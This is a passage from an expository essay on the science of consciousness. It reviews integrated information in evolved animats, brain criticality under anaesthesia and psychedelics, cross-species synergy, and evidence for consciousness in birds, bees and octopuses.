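| Catch 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 | The best scored 89.8%; all 8 runs above 90% had integrated brains |

An animat can distinguish sizes 1 and 3 from a single sensor reading, though it needs some memory to tell which way the block is moving. To sort sizes 3 to 6, it has to combine readings from at least three moments. Integration was highest in this task, as the researchers had predicted. It also rose in the easiest task when the researchers disabled a sensor or a motor, which made the animats rely more on memory. Adding a little noise to the sensors didn't increase integration on average.

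But many successful animats weren't integrated. Of the 35 that ended with perfect scores in the two easier tasks, 13 had a Φ of zero. Integration wasn't always a step towards success either. In one run, a complex appeared as fitness rose, but about 4,600 generations later it disappeared and fitness jumped again. In another run, by contrast, a complex formed shortly before the animats went from 87.5% to a perfect score.

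### Why feedback can save units

The proposed explanation is that feedback lets a small network do more. Suppose an animat needs to count how many time steps a block has been overhead, stopping at three. Two binary units can store the four possible counts as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right-hand unit has to flip at each step until the count reaches 11 and then stay on, so its next state must depend on the left-hand unit. The left-hand unit has to switch on after 01, so its next state must depend on the right-hand unit. Every other way of assigning the counts to two units also requires this mutual dependence.

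Without feedback between units, the animat needs a third unit. The units can then form a one-way chain, switching on one after another and staying on. This chain counts just as well, but its Φ is zero.

Combinations of units can also do things that the same units can't do separately. Albantakis and Tononi's *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015) attributes the success of high-Φ animats to their fitting more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

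Integrated solutions were also more varied. Among the animats that solved the easiest block task perfectly, those with integrated brains together showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, while those without showed 44. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that this variety would help a population adapt when its environment changes, since some members may already be suited to the new conditions.

Social life may create a similar need for memory and context. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis evolved animats in groups of different sizes. Φ was highest in medium-sized groups, and significantly lower when an animat's fitness didn't depend on its interactions with others.

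Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the economy argument is limited, because a network with a Φ of zero can solve any of these tasks given enough units and time. This is possible for the same reason that the unfolding argument works. How much evolution favours feedback therefore depends on how much of a disadvantage extra units are. Neurons use energy and take up space, but the cerebellum shows that evolution sometimes adds tens of billions of them in circuits with little feedback.

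The argument also gives no reason to expect *maximal* integration. Selection should favour as much feedback as an animal's way of life requires, and extra connections have disadvantages. Joshi and colleagues point out that their simulations left these disadvantages out, which may be why some of their animats were much more integrated than they needed to be.

### Simple behaviour can favour less integration

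*Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles* (Pae and Krichmar, 2025) found that Φ fell as behaviour improved. Braitenberg vehicles are simple robots that steer towards or away from a light. In the simplest design, each of two light sensors controls the speed of one wheel. Pae and Krichmar put four fully interconnected units between the sensors and the wheels, and selected the vehicles whose paths came closest to those of the simple design.

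Researchers evolved four types of vehicle over 1,000 generations. The 2014 version of Φ fell in all four types, and its average was mostly below 1. One early vehicle had a Φ of 2.09 despite steering poorly, while a later one of the same type steered well with a Φ of zero.

The economy argument would predict this. The vehicles were imitating robots that react directly to light, so they didn't need memory, and evolution could simplify their brains. The starting points matter too. The animats in the block tasks began with no connections, so their Φ started at zero and could only rise, while the vehicles began with random connections among all their internal units.

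Some of the fall may also come from how Pae and Krichmar calculated Φ. They used 1,000 observed steps to estimate how each network state leads to the next, so they had no data on states that a vehicle never entered. A vehicle with more predictable behaviour probably enters fewer states, which could change its Φ even if its wiring stayed the same.

### Rewarding integration directly

If integration is useful, rewarding it might help a population evolve faster. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried this with a block-catching task and a task in which a network with no source of randomness had to produce a sequence that looked random. They calculated fitness as

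fitness = 1.1^P × (1 + M / M_max)

where P is the animat's performance and M is the measure they wanted to reward. An animat with the highest possible M would have double the fitness of one that performed equally well with M at zero, which is worth about seven extra points of performance.

The reward can help because a mutation may make a brain more integrated before it affects behaviour. Such a mutation could normally disappear easily by chance, but the reward makes it spread, so later mutations can build on it.

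Rewarding a simplified form of Φ improved evolution in both tasks, but so did rewarding a longer genome or a longer path between the most distant units. In block-catching, rewarding a longer genome or sparser connections worked better than rewarding integration. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving evolution more material to act on, and rewarding integration is only one way to do that. Animats rewarded only for integration, and not for performance, improved very little at producing random sequences.

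### Integration during learning

According to *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026), earlier work also found that a measure of integration rose during training in simulated agents that learn from rewards, broadly in line with the rewards they earned.

Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2026), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, simulated agents that learned to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. The agents learned by reducing variational free energy, the quantity that Seth uses to connect perception with staying alive. Lower free energy correlated with higher integration on some of the team's four measures. The correlation was sometimes weak, but it was stronger in agents with larger internal models. The team simplified what the agents learned, because those that had to learn everything at once usually ended up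 repeating the same turn.

In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar relationship in living neurons. They grew 12 cultures on chips covered with electrodes and ran 27 experiments. In each experiment, a computer switched two hidden signals on and off, and 32 electrodes delivered pulses. Half the electrodes mainly reflected one signal and half the other, but the pulses were partly random. A culture received 100 sessions of 256 rounds of pulses, which took about 14 hours.

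The neurons gradually began to respond differently depending on which hidden signal was on. To describe this as learning, the team used a model in which the neurons' activity represents an estimate of the hidden signals. In that model,

free energy = Bayesian surprise − accuracy

Bayesian surprise is how far the pulses shift the estimate, and accuracy is how well the estimate accounts for the pulses. Both had increased by the final session, but accuracy had increased more, so free energy had fallen.

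To get a proxy for Φ, the team measured synergy between pairs of electrodes, which is information the two carried jointly but neither carried alone. They then looked for the group of electrodes that was hardest to divide without losing synergy. The proxy rose in the early sessions and later fell, but ended slightly higher than it started. The size of the group followed the same pattern.

Better performance did not always come with more integration. The proxy's correlation with accuracy averaged only 0.38 and was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments. Its correlation with Bayesian surprise was much stronger, averaging 0.89. Integration therefore seems to have depended more on how much the neurons revised their estimates than on how good those estimates were.

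Mayama and colleagues suggest that integration rises as neurons form stronger connections, then falls as their responses become stable and selective. They compare this to learning an instrument, where early practice takes effort and attention but skilled playing feels more automatic. Pae and Krichmar similarly compare their vehicles to animals whose planned behaviour turns into habit. However, neither experiment measured experience, and the cultures had no bodies and performed a very simple task. A harder task might keep integration high for much longer.

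The rise-and-fall pattern may also explain too much, because it can fit either a rise or a fall in Φ. Mayama and colleagues suggest that earlier simulations, in which Φ rose over evolution, captured only the rising part. Someone could equally say that the Braitenberg vehicles were on the falling part. To test the idea, researchers would have to predict when integration will peak, perhaps from the point at which a network's estimates change fastest.

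### Could evolution select for consciousness?

Even if evolution favours integration in some environments, it could have favoured consciousness itself only if consciousness affects behaviour. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, discuss this using philosophers' "zombies", imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. Such creatures would have survived and reproduced just as well as our ancestors.

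Researchers have proposed several ways consciousness might help an animal. In *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) link the origin of consciousness to a kind of open-ended learning that lets animals recognise new combinations of stimuli and adjust their goals to their needs. In *The function(s) of consciousness*, Lacalli (2024) argues that consciousness first evolved to let an animal's own memories influence its motives, so that behaviour could change within a lifetime instead of over generations. In GNWT, the benefit would be that many specialised systems can use the same information at once.

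These theories would explain why consciousness evolved if the abilities they describe require it, but it is hard to show that an animal couldn't have the same abilities unconsciously. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness has a function, because this leads to testable predictions. Testability is a good reason to investigate the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence against the view that consciousness is a by-product of complex brains.

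IIT doesn't fully fit either view. It identifies consciousness with a physical structure that affects what an animal does, so consciousness isn't a by-product with no effects. But a network with a Φ of zero can produce the same behaviour if it has enough units. So if IIT is true, evolution favoured consciousness because conscious brains could produce useful behaviour with fewer resources, not because unconscious ones couldn't produce it. Albantakis and colleagues say that their results could help explain why consciousness evolved, and this seems right if IIT is true. If IIT is false, the results explain only why some brains have a lot of feedback.

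Whether a network like an animat's would be conscious depends on the theory. Under IIT, a physical circuit with the same feedback as an integrated animat would have a tiny amount of consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory gives no reason to think so, because animats learn nothing during their lives. *Consciousness at sea* notes that some higher-order theories date consciousness to the origin of human language or thought, while other views extend it to all living things. LeDoux (2025) adds in *What the functions of consciousness are* that different kinds of consciousness may have evolved for different reasons.

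In 1890 the psychologist William James gave what may be the best argument that selection has shaped experience. Injuries usually hurt, and eating when hungry is usually pleasant. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they match what is good and bad for us so well. The laws connecting brains with experience might guarantee the match even if feelings had no effect, but it would then be a coincidence that the laws do so.

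James's argument is about which feelings accompany which events, though, not how conscious an animal is overall. An animal benefits if burns hurt enough to make it pull away and avoid the fire next time. But it wouldn't necessarily benefit from being more conscious in general, so selection could have shaped pain and pleasure in great detail without pushing brains towards the highest possible level of consciousness.

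## Do brains work near a maximum of integration?

Brains may have ended up close to the highest possible integration even if natural selection never favoured it. Many neuroscientists and physicists think that healthy brains stay near *criticality*, the boundary between ordered and disordered activity. If integration is highest at that boundary, a waking brain may be close to the most integrated state its wiring allows.

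### How activity spreads

Suppose that each active neuron makes σ others fire at the next step, on average. This number is the *branching ratio*. Starting from one active neuron, the average number active after t steps is σᵗ, so small differences in σ matter a lot:

- If σ is 0.9, the network is subcritical and the activity soon dies out. A whole cascade involves 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 neurons on average.
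- If σ is 1, the network is critical and the average stays the same. Most cascades still die out quickly, but a few become enormous.
- If σ is 1.1, the network is supercritical. The average would grow more than 13,000-fold in 100 steps if the network were large enough.

At the critical point, the probability of a cascade of s neurons is roughly proportional to s^(−3/2). A cascade of 1,000 neurons is then about 32 times rarer than one of 100, and one of 10,000 is about 32 times rarer again. This relationship is a *power law*, which means no cascade size is typical. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that bursts of activity in rat cortex grown in a dish roughly followed this law. Neuroscientists call such bursts neuronal avalanches.

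Integration requires distant parts of a network to affect one another, and variety requires different causes to have different effects. In a subcritical network, a signal usually disappears before it gets far. In a supercritical one, almost any signal that survives ends up activating the whole network, so the final pattern can't be used to tell where the signal began. Near the boundary between the two, a signal can travel a long way and still leave a distinctive pattern.

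The MaxCon theory similarly proposes that waking brains tend to maximise the number of ways their regions can connect. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* illustrates this with a few regions that count as connected when their activity is correlated. Four regions form six pairs. If all six pairs are connected, only one pattern is possible, and if just one pair is connected, six are. The number is highest, at 20, when three pairs are connected. But this number measures only the variety of patterns, not their integration, and 4 of the 20 patterns leave one region with no connection to the rest.

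### What peaks at the critical point?

Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, calculated Φ itself, using the 2014 version of IIT. This limited them to tiny networks, so they generated 159 random networks with five nodes each. Every node in a network was connected to every other, but the strengths of the connections varied.

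The nodes followed the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnets. Each node points up or down and tends to align with the nodes it is connected to. A flip that works against this tendency has an energy cost, ΔE, and happens with probability

exp(−ΔE / T)

where T is the temperature. In a cold network, the nodes nearly always agree. In a hot one, they flip almost at random. Popiel and colleagues tried 200 temperatures and found the transition between these conditions at about T = 1.8.

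Φ fluctuated most at this temperature, but it wasn't necessarily highest there, since it could also be high in colder networks, where it hardly changed over time. Popiel and colleagues conclude that networks are most conscious at the critical point because Φ is large and varies a lot there. This doesn't follow from IIT, which measures the quantity of consciousness by Φ, not by how much Φ fluctuates. A network whose Φ swings between high and low values may well have less consciousness on average than one whose Φ stays high.

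Models of whole brains are too large for Φ, so researchers use proxies. Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, simulated the cortex's electrical activity under hundreds of settings. They were interested in a different critical point, the edge of chaos. If two copies of a system start in almost the same state, the gap between them changes roughly as

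gap after time t = initial gap × e^(λt)

When λ is positive, tiny differences grow and the system is chaotic. When λ is negative, they shrink and the system settles into a stable or repeating pattern. The edge of chaos is at λ = 0.

The simulated signals were hardest to compress near this edge. The settings that represented waking were close to the peak, slightly to the chaotic side. Those for anaesthesia were much more chaotic, and those for seizures were on the repetitive side.

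However, Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, point out that compression captures differentiation but not, directly, integration. For example, a set of unrelated noise sources would be very hard to compress. The complexity of a brain's response to stimulation is a better guide, because a response has to spread to become complex. In the whole-brain model from *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, the same kind of activity produced both complex responses and complex spontaneous signals. The two kinds of complexity may therefore peak together in real brains, at least in ordinary conditions.

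### Anaesthesia, seizures and brain injury

Toker and colleagues tested their predictions on recordings from humans and macaques. They scored slow brain activity from 0, for a repeating pattern, to 1, for chaos. In three patients and two macaques, anaesthesia made the activity more chaotic and less complex than in waking. During generalised seizures in three people, it became more regular and also less complex. So complexity fell whether activity became more chaotic or more regular than in waking, as the model had predicted.

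Toker and colleagues also analysed recordings from four people with traumatic brain injuries, whose activity moved closer to the estimated edge of chaos as they recovered consciousness. To decide which score counted as the edge, the team tried 19 values on data from these patients and the people who had anaesthesia or seizures, and chose one that separated conscious from unconscious recordings well. That value needs testing on new patients. The team also classed patients as unconscious if they neither answered questions nor moved purposefully, which would miss anyone who was conscious but unable to show it.

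Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, separated consciousness from responsiveness. All 15 volunteers became unresponsive, five each on propofol, xenon and ketamine, but only those on ketamine reported vivid dreams afterwards. Propofol and xenon made avalanches fewer, smaller and less varied, and lowered the branching ratio. Ketamine left most of these measures close to their waking values, though avalanches became somewhat shorter.

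Maschke and colleagues also used the EEG recorded just before the magnetic pulses to predict each person's PCI, the complexity of the brain's response to those pulses. For a person whose data they had left out, the prediction was off by only 0.065 on average. This suggests that PCI depends largely on how close the brain already is to criticality. But PCI differs so much between conscious and unconscious people that a method could predict it quite well just by detecting whether the person was conscious.

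The results also show why "distance from criticality" is ambiguous. Propofol made the brain subcritical, meaning that activity died out sooner, and more chaotic, meaning that small differences grew faster. Both can happen at once because they concern two different boundaries. A brain could be near one boundary and far from the other, and integration might not be highest at either.

Newer work extends the findings to the thalamus. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Toker and colleagues in which both the thalamus and the cortex were near the edge of chaos during waking and moved away from it during anaesthesia and seizures. Nobody has yet tested this directly by recording from the thalamus in patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness.

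### Is it really criticality?

Power laws are the traditional evidence for criticality, but they can have other causes. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, also criticise a stricter test. If the probabilities of an avalanche's size and duration follow power laws with exponents −a and −b, and average size grows with duration to the power c, then a critical system should satisfy

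(b − 1) / (a − 1) = c

One of Maschke and colleagues' measures is the deviation from this equation. Sipling and colleagues point out that the equation holds for any system without a typical scale, critical or not.

Sipling and colleagues instead propose that spiking uses up resources, such as the cell's energy supply, that take much longer to recover. The level of these resources depends on how active a neuron has been, so it works as a kind of memory. In a model with such resources, avalanches followed power laws across a more than threefold range of recovery times. If this explanation is right, the brain would not have to stay close to a single critical point. They suggest testing it by gradually slowing energy production in cultured neurons. The power laws should soon disappear if the neurons were near a critical point, but should persist for some time if the resource explanation is correct.

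The branching ratio has problems too. Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*, examined three models with known critical points. In two of them, a network of spiking neurons and a model of the whole brain, the observed ratio of activity at one moment to activity just before spent the least time near 1 at the critical point, because activity fluctuated most there. One might expect the ratio to stay close to 1 in a critical network. Du and colleagues propose measuring how sharply the statistics of activity change as the ratio passes through 1. This change was sharpest near the critical point in all three models.

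Studies of real brains sometimes find opposite effects. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes one study in which anaesthesia strengthened the correlations between brain activity at distant times, and another in which it weakened them.

These problems weaken the inference that waking brains are at a special point where integration is highest, but not the finding that conscious and unconscious brains differ on several of these measures. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* notes that researchers have found the usual signs of criticality in cultures of rat neurons, so if those signs are reliable, criticality can't be sufficient for consciousness.

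### Synergy in humans and macaques

Another approach is to compare how different species' brains combine information. As *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* explains, the information that two brain regions carry together has four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either region, like the temperature shown by two thermometers in the same room. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if two people each toss a coin, you need to see both coins to know whether they match. That answer is 1 bit of synergistic information.

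In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues applied this idea to brain scans. A region's past activity carries information about its own future activity and that of other regions. The team split this information into redundant and synergistic parts. Redundancy was most common among directly connected regions that handle sensation and movement, while synergy was more common in networks involved in complex thought.

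They then compared humans with macaques. In Mapping Ignorance's *What is it about the human brain that makes our cognition superior?*, they report that synergy made up a larger share of the information flow in humans, while both species relied equally on redundancy. The prefrontal cortex relied mostly on redundancy in macaques but was rich in synergy in humans. Regions that are much larger in humans than in chimpanzees also relied more on synergy.

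These results suggest that human brains combine information more than macaque brains do, but they don't show how close either species' brain is to a maximum. Scanners measure slow changes in blood oxygen, and the calculation finds statistical relations rather than the causes and effects that define Φ. A comparison of two species also can't show that evolution selected for synergy. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* suggests that the cortex expanded because it allowed flexible learning in changing environments. If so, synergy may be part of how that learning works, or a by-product of it.

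The link with consciousness is weaker still. Synergy falls when drugs make people unconscious, but that doesn't mean an awake human is more conscious than an awake macaque. The extra prefrontal synergy would matter in global neuronal workspace theory but might not in IIT, whose supporters expect the main complex to exclude much of the prefrontal cortex.

Synergy also occurs outside the most advanced regions. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* reports it in the auditory cortex of five marmosets, even at early stages of processing. In a computer model of the same brain areas, synergy between the auditory and frontal regions appeared only when strong long-distance connections ran in both directions.

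A brain that maximised synergy would also be fragile, because synergistic information is lost when any one of its sources fails. If you can't see one of two coins, you can't tell whether they match, but if one of two thermometers breaks, you can still read the temperature from the other. In The Conversation (2022), the researchers describe a trade-off between integration and reliability and conclude that the brain needs both.

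### Is ordinary waking the ceiling?

Psychedelic drugs provide some evidence that ordinary waking is not the maximum. If it were, every change of state would lower integration or leave it the same. In 16 people who took LSD, Toker and colleagues found that slow activity became slightly less chaotic while the complexity of the signals rose. Their model had predicted this, because a mildly chaotic brain has to become more stable to reach the edge of chaos. People whose activity became more stable also tended to report a more intense experience (correlation 0.55).

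In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that low doses of ketamine, psilocybin and LSD all made spontaneous brain signals more diverse than a placebo did. Nadine Farnes and colleagues didn't find the same rise in PCI when they tested low-dose ketamine in 2020, and neither did Andres Ort and colleagues when they later tested psilocybin.

| Drug | Diversity of spontaneous signals, compared with waking | PCI |
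|---|---|---|
| Ketamine, low dose | Higher | No clear change |
| Ketamine, anaesthetic dose | About the same | In the range for conscious people |
| Psilocybin | Higher | No clear change |
| LSD | Higher | Apparently untested |

One explanation is that psychedelics make ongoing activity less predictable without changing how brain regions affect one another, so activity becomes more varied but no more integrated. The other explanation is that PCI misses a real increase. Researchers designed it to separate conscious from unconscious people, so it may be insensitive to differences above the normal waking level. They also average the responses to many pulses, which would remove any extra variation between responses.

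Even if LSD really increases both variety and integration, someone on it may not be more conscious overall, since they might lose something on another dimension, such as control over attention. The reported intensity of a drug's effects doesn't measure overall consciousness either, since an experience can be intense because it is narrow, as severe pain often is.

*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) reports that deep meditation moves the brain closer to criticality without drugs, though earlier studies had mixed results. *From structure to experience* (2026) notes that only a few studies have tested whether psychedelics have this effect. Ordinary waking is therefore plausibly below the maximum for spontaneous diversity, but we don't know whether it is below the maximum for integration.

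### Wiring, energy and compromise

Connections also take up space and use energy. The 16 billion neurons in the human cortex make about 10²⁰ possible pairs, but each neuron connects to only some thousands of others, so about one pair in a million is directly connected. Wiring up every pair would require far more fibre than a skull could hold. Neurons also need energy to grow long fibres and to recover after each spike, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, although it makes up only about 2% of body weight.

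Ed Bullmore and Olaf Sporns argued in 2012 that brain networks are a compromise between these costs and the benefits of efficient communication. Most connections are short and join neighbouring neurons into clusters. Fewer, longer connections link the clusters, often through highly connected hubs. Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag showed in 2006 that rearranging the parts of a macaque's cortex or a worm's nervous system could shorten the total wiring considerably. But signals would then pass through more intermediate steps, so the extra wiring seems useful.

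This compromise still seems to produce a lot of integration. Arsiwalla and Verschure calculated a version of integrated information for a map of the human brain with 998 regions and about 28,000 connections. The real network scored higher than one with the same connection strengths rearranged at random. However, the calculation assumed simplified, linear activity, and scoring higher than a random network is much easier than reaching the maximum.

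A simple model shows why a good compromise usually falls short of the maximum. Suppose x is the amount of long-range wiring, I(x) is the benefit an animal gets from integration, and C(x) is the cost. Selection favours the x that maximises I(x) − C(x). At that point, a little more wiring would add as much cost as benefit. Where integration is at its maximum, however, more wiring would add cost but no benefit, so the best design has less wiring than the most integrated one.

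For example, if I(x) = 10x − x² and C(x) = 4x, integration is highest at x = 5, where it equals 25. But I(x) − C(x) is largest at x = 3, where integration is 21, or 84% of the maximum. The numbers are invented, but this difference peaks below maximum integration whenever adding wiring uses resources. Sipling and colleagues make a related point about criticality. An animal's brain may only need to process information well enough for the task, and beyond that, saving energy may matter more.

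Staying some distance from a critical point may also be beneficial. If the branching ratio were exactly 1, a slight increase in excitability could start runaway activity, as in a seizure. In 2018 Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated a typical ratio of about 0.98 in the cortex of living animals, which would make the average cascade about 50 neurons. For the edge of chaos, Toker and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that a network's memory declines more slowly with distance from the edge on the chaotic side than on the stable side. A brain that can't control its state precisely might therefore do better if it is slightly chaotic.

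Even so, a brain could be near-optimal for its size and energy supply. The cerebellum is a better reason to doubt this, because a brain designed only for integration would presumably use much of the cerebellum's space and energy for something more like cortex. That might make the animal more conscious, but it would also make it badly coordinated. Nobody can yet say how much integration we lose by having a cerebellum, because nobody has calculated the maximum for a network the size of a brain.

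## Can brains built differently from ours support consciousness?

Most of the evidence about consciousness comes from brains with a six-layered cerebral cortex, which only mammals have. If animals with other kinds of brain are also conscious, the cortex is one of several designs that can support consciousness. Many researchers now lean towards this view. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by scientists and philosophers in 2024, cites strong evidence of conscious experience in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects and octopuses.

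### Birds' forebrains

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago (Nieder, 2021, *Consciousness without cortex*). Both groups inherited a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, the top of the pallium expanded into the layered cortex, while in birds a lower region expanded into a thick mass of cell clusters. The neurons in these clusters form circuits like those of the cortex, but they belong to types that the mammalian cortex doesn't have.

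According to one proposal, consciousness depends on layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which combine two streams of input. If birds are conscious, either that mechanism isn't necessary or other types of neuron can do the same job.

Birds' brains are small but densely packed with neurons. *Bird brains* describes a cell count by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, and that a larger share of those neurons are in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. So the cerebellum, which seems to add little to experience in humans, has a much smaller share of the neurons in a parrot's brain than in a mammal's.

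In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that part of the bird pallium resembles a cortex. They used polarised light to determine which way the nerve fibres run, and injected tracers to follow local connections. According to *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025), the sensory areas have layers and columns, with fibres crossing at right angles and the same small circuit repeated throughout. But the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which birds use much as mammals use the prefrontal cortex, is not organised this way.

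Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers help with sensory processing because they preserve the spatial arrangement of an image while separate circuits analyse its edges, brightness and colour. On this view, conscious processing does not need layers. That conclusion holds only if a bird's experience depends on the NCL. If it depends on the sensory areas, as recurrent processing theory and IIT would imply, a conscious bird might still rely on something like a cortex.

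### The crow experiment

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for neurons in the NCL whose activity followed what a crow perceived rather than what was on the screen. They trained two carrion crows on a task with three stages:

1. In half the trials, a grey stimulus appeared for 0.3 seconds. In the other half, the screen stayed black. The researchers made some stimuli so faint that the crow reported them only about half the time.
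2. The crow waited 2.5 seconds.
3. A coloured square appeared. If the crow had seen the stimulus, it had to move its head for red and keep still for blue. If it had seen nothing, the rule was reversed.

The crow couldn't plan a movement while waiting, because it didn't yet know which colour would appear. Any brain activity during the wait that predicted its answer must therefore have reflected something else.

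At first, the neurons' activity mainly reflected how bright the stimulus was. Later it predicted whether the crow would report seeing anything. Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the recordings of 480 neurons in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. Of the 165 neurons that responded selectively during the wait, 47 also distinguished faint stimuli that the crow reported from equally faint ones it missed. Nineteen of these fired more for the reported stimuli, and 28 for the missed ones.

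The signal from each neuron was modest. Given one stimulus the crow reported and one it missed, a typical neuron's firing rate would identify which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even this figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers selected neurons that showed this difference. False alarms, in which the crow reported a stimulus although the screen had stayed black, allowed a somewhat fairer test because they weren't used in the selection. The neurons distinguished false alarms from correct reports that there was no stimulus about 55% of the time.

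Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, praises the experiment but rejects its conclusion. He argues that the crows made a perceptual decision, a choice about whether a stimulus was there, rather than reporting an experience. An animal might make such a decision without feeling anything. The coloured square separates the decision from the movement, but not from any experience the crow may have had. Every animal makes choices based on noisy signals, and its brain activity must differ when it makes a different choice.

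This objection seems right about what the experiment can prove. But researchers have used similar recordings to study consciousness in monkeys, and someone who trusts them there has some reason to trust them in crows. The results therefore make crow consciousness more plausible mainly to people who already think this type of signal accompanies experience. Supporters of IIT would have a further doubt because the recordings came from the NCL, which resembles the prefrontal cortex. They would treat its activity as part of remembering and deciding, much as they treat prefrontal activity in humans.

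Clever behaviour is even weaker evidence. In one experiment that Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, roosters saw the shadow of a bird of prey. They gave alarm calls when they could see another rooster behind glass, but not when they were alone or facing a mirror. They evidently didn't treat their reflection as another bird, but we can't infer from this whether they feel fear. Failing a self-recognition test isn't evidence against consciousness either. In the standard mirror test, a child has to notice a mark on their own face. Only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and 6 years passed, and nobody doubts that the other 80 were conscious.

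If crows are conscious, their common ancestor with mammals may have been conscious too, in which case reptiles probably are as well. If that ancestor wasn't, consciousness evolved at least twice. That would be better evidence that the cortex isn't special, because two lineages would have reached the same result with different cells and a different layout.

### A bee's view of the world

A bee has about a million neurons and no pallium at all. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue that insects have experience anyway. They start from Merker's proposal that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex:

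1. Structures in the vertebrate midbrain combine information about the surroundings, the body's movements and the animal's needs into a single model of the world from the animal's point of view.
2. Having such a model is enough for subjective experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same thing.
4. So insects have subjective experience.

The third step relies on two brain regions. The central complex tracks which way the insect is heading. When a fly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes, and its brain uses a copy of the turning command to cancel out this motion. The fly can then distinguish its own movement from movement in the world. The mushroom bodies learn which smells and sights are worth approaching, and signals about the insect's condition adjust their output, so food attracts a fly only when the fly is hungry.

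In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) have since made the argument rely less on a resemblance to the midbrain. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, save enough energy to get home, and learn from a reward that comes only at the end of a long flight. They propose that the bee manages these tasks by converting what it senses, needs and remembers into a common format, in which it can estimate the value of each possible action. They call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, and think it gives an animal a first-person perspective. The nematode worm *C. elegans* probably lacks one, because its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another instead of entering a common format.

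The second step is the weakest. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that Barron and Klein's case can be no stronger than the evidence for Merker's theory. That evidence comes mainly from children born with little cortex, who can't report any experience. Birch also cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there better than chance. Their midbrain is intact, so an intact midbrain apparently isn't enough for *visual* experience.

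Klein and Barron could answer that these patients are still conscious, and that in mammals the interface has come to rely on the cortex for its visual input. That would explain the blindness, but not why the midbrain's own visual signals produce no experience even though they seem to guide the patients' guesses.

Birch sees a dilemma for any theory of consciousness applied to animals. The theories with the best evidence rely on people who can describe their experiences, and it is hard to know how much of a human brain these theories require for consciousness. Theories that require less are easy to apply to insects, but their evidence has to come from subjects who can't describe their experiences.

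Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in structures of this kind is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some traits are inherited together by assuming that genes lie on chromosomes, without knowing how chromosomes carry heredity. Morgan could check his assumption by breeding flies and counting the offspring with each trait, but there is no equivalent count of experiences to check theirs.

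Another objection is that an engineer could build a robot that corrects for its own movement and weighs its goals, and few people would call it conscious. Klein and Barron reply that a system must solve the problem in the right way, and they doubt that a robot vacuum cleaner does. But they say that the exact transformation the interface performs is still unknown, which makes it hard to check whether a bee performs it. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* accepts that no particular brain region is essential, but similarly argues that insects should be compared with humans on the specific computations that produce human experience. It finds the case for insects unconvincing on that basis.

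In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review the growing behavioural research on emotion, attention, prediction, active sleep and the distinction between self and other. They accept that none of it gives formal certainty that insects are conscious. Several lines of evidence are better than one, but these all share the gap that Gutfreund identified in the crow experiment.

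### One octopus or several subjects?

Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, but most of them are outside the brain. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives these figures:

| Part | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million |
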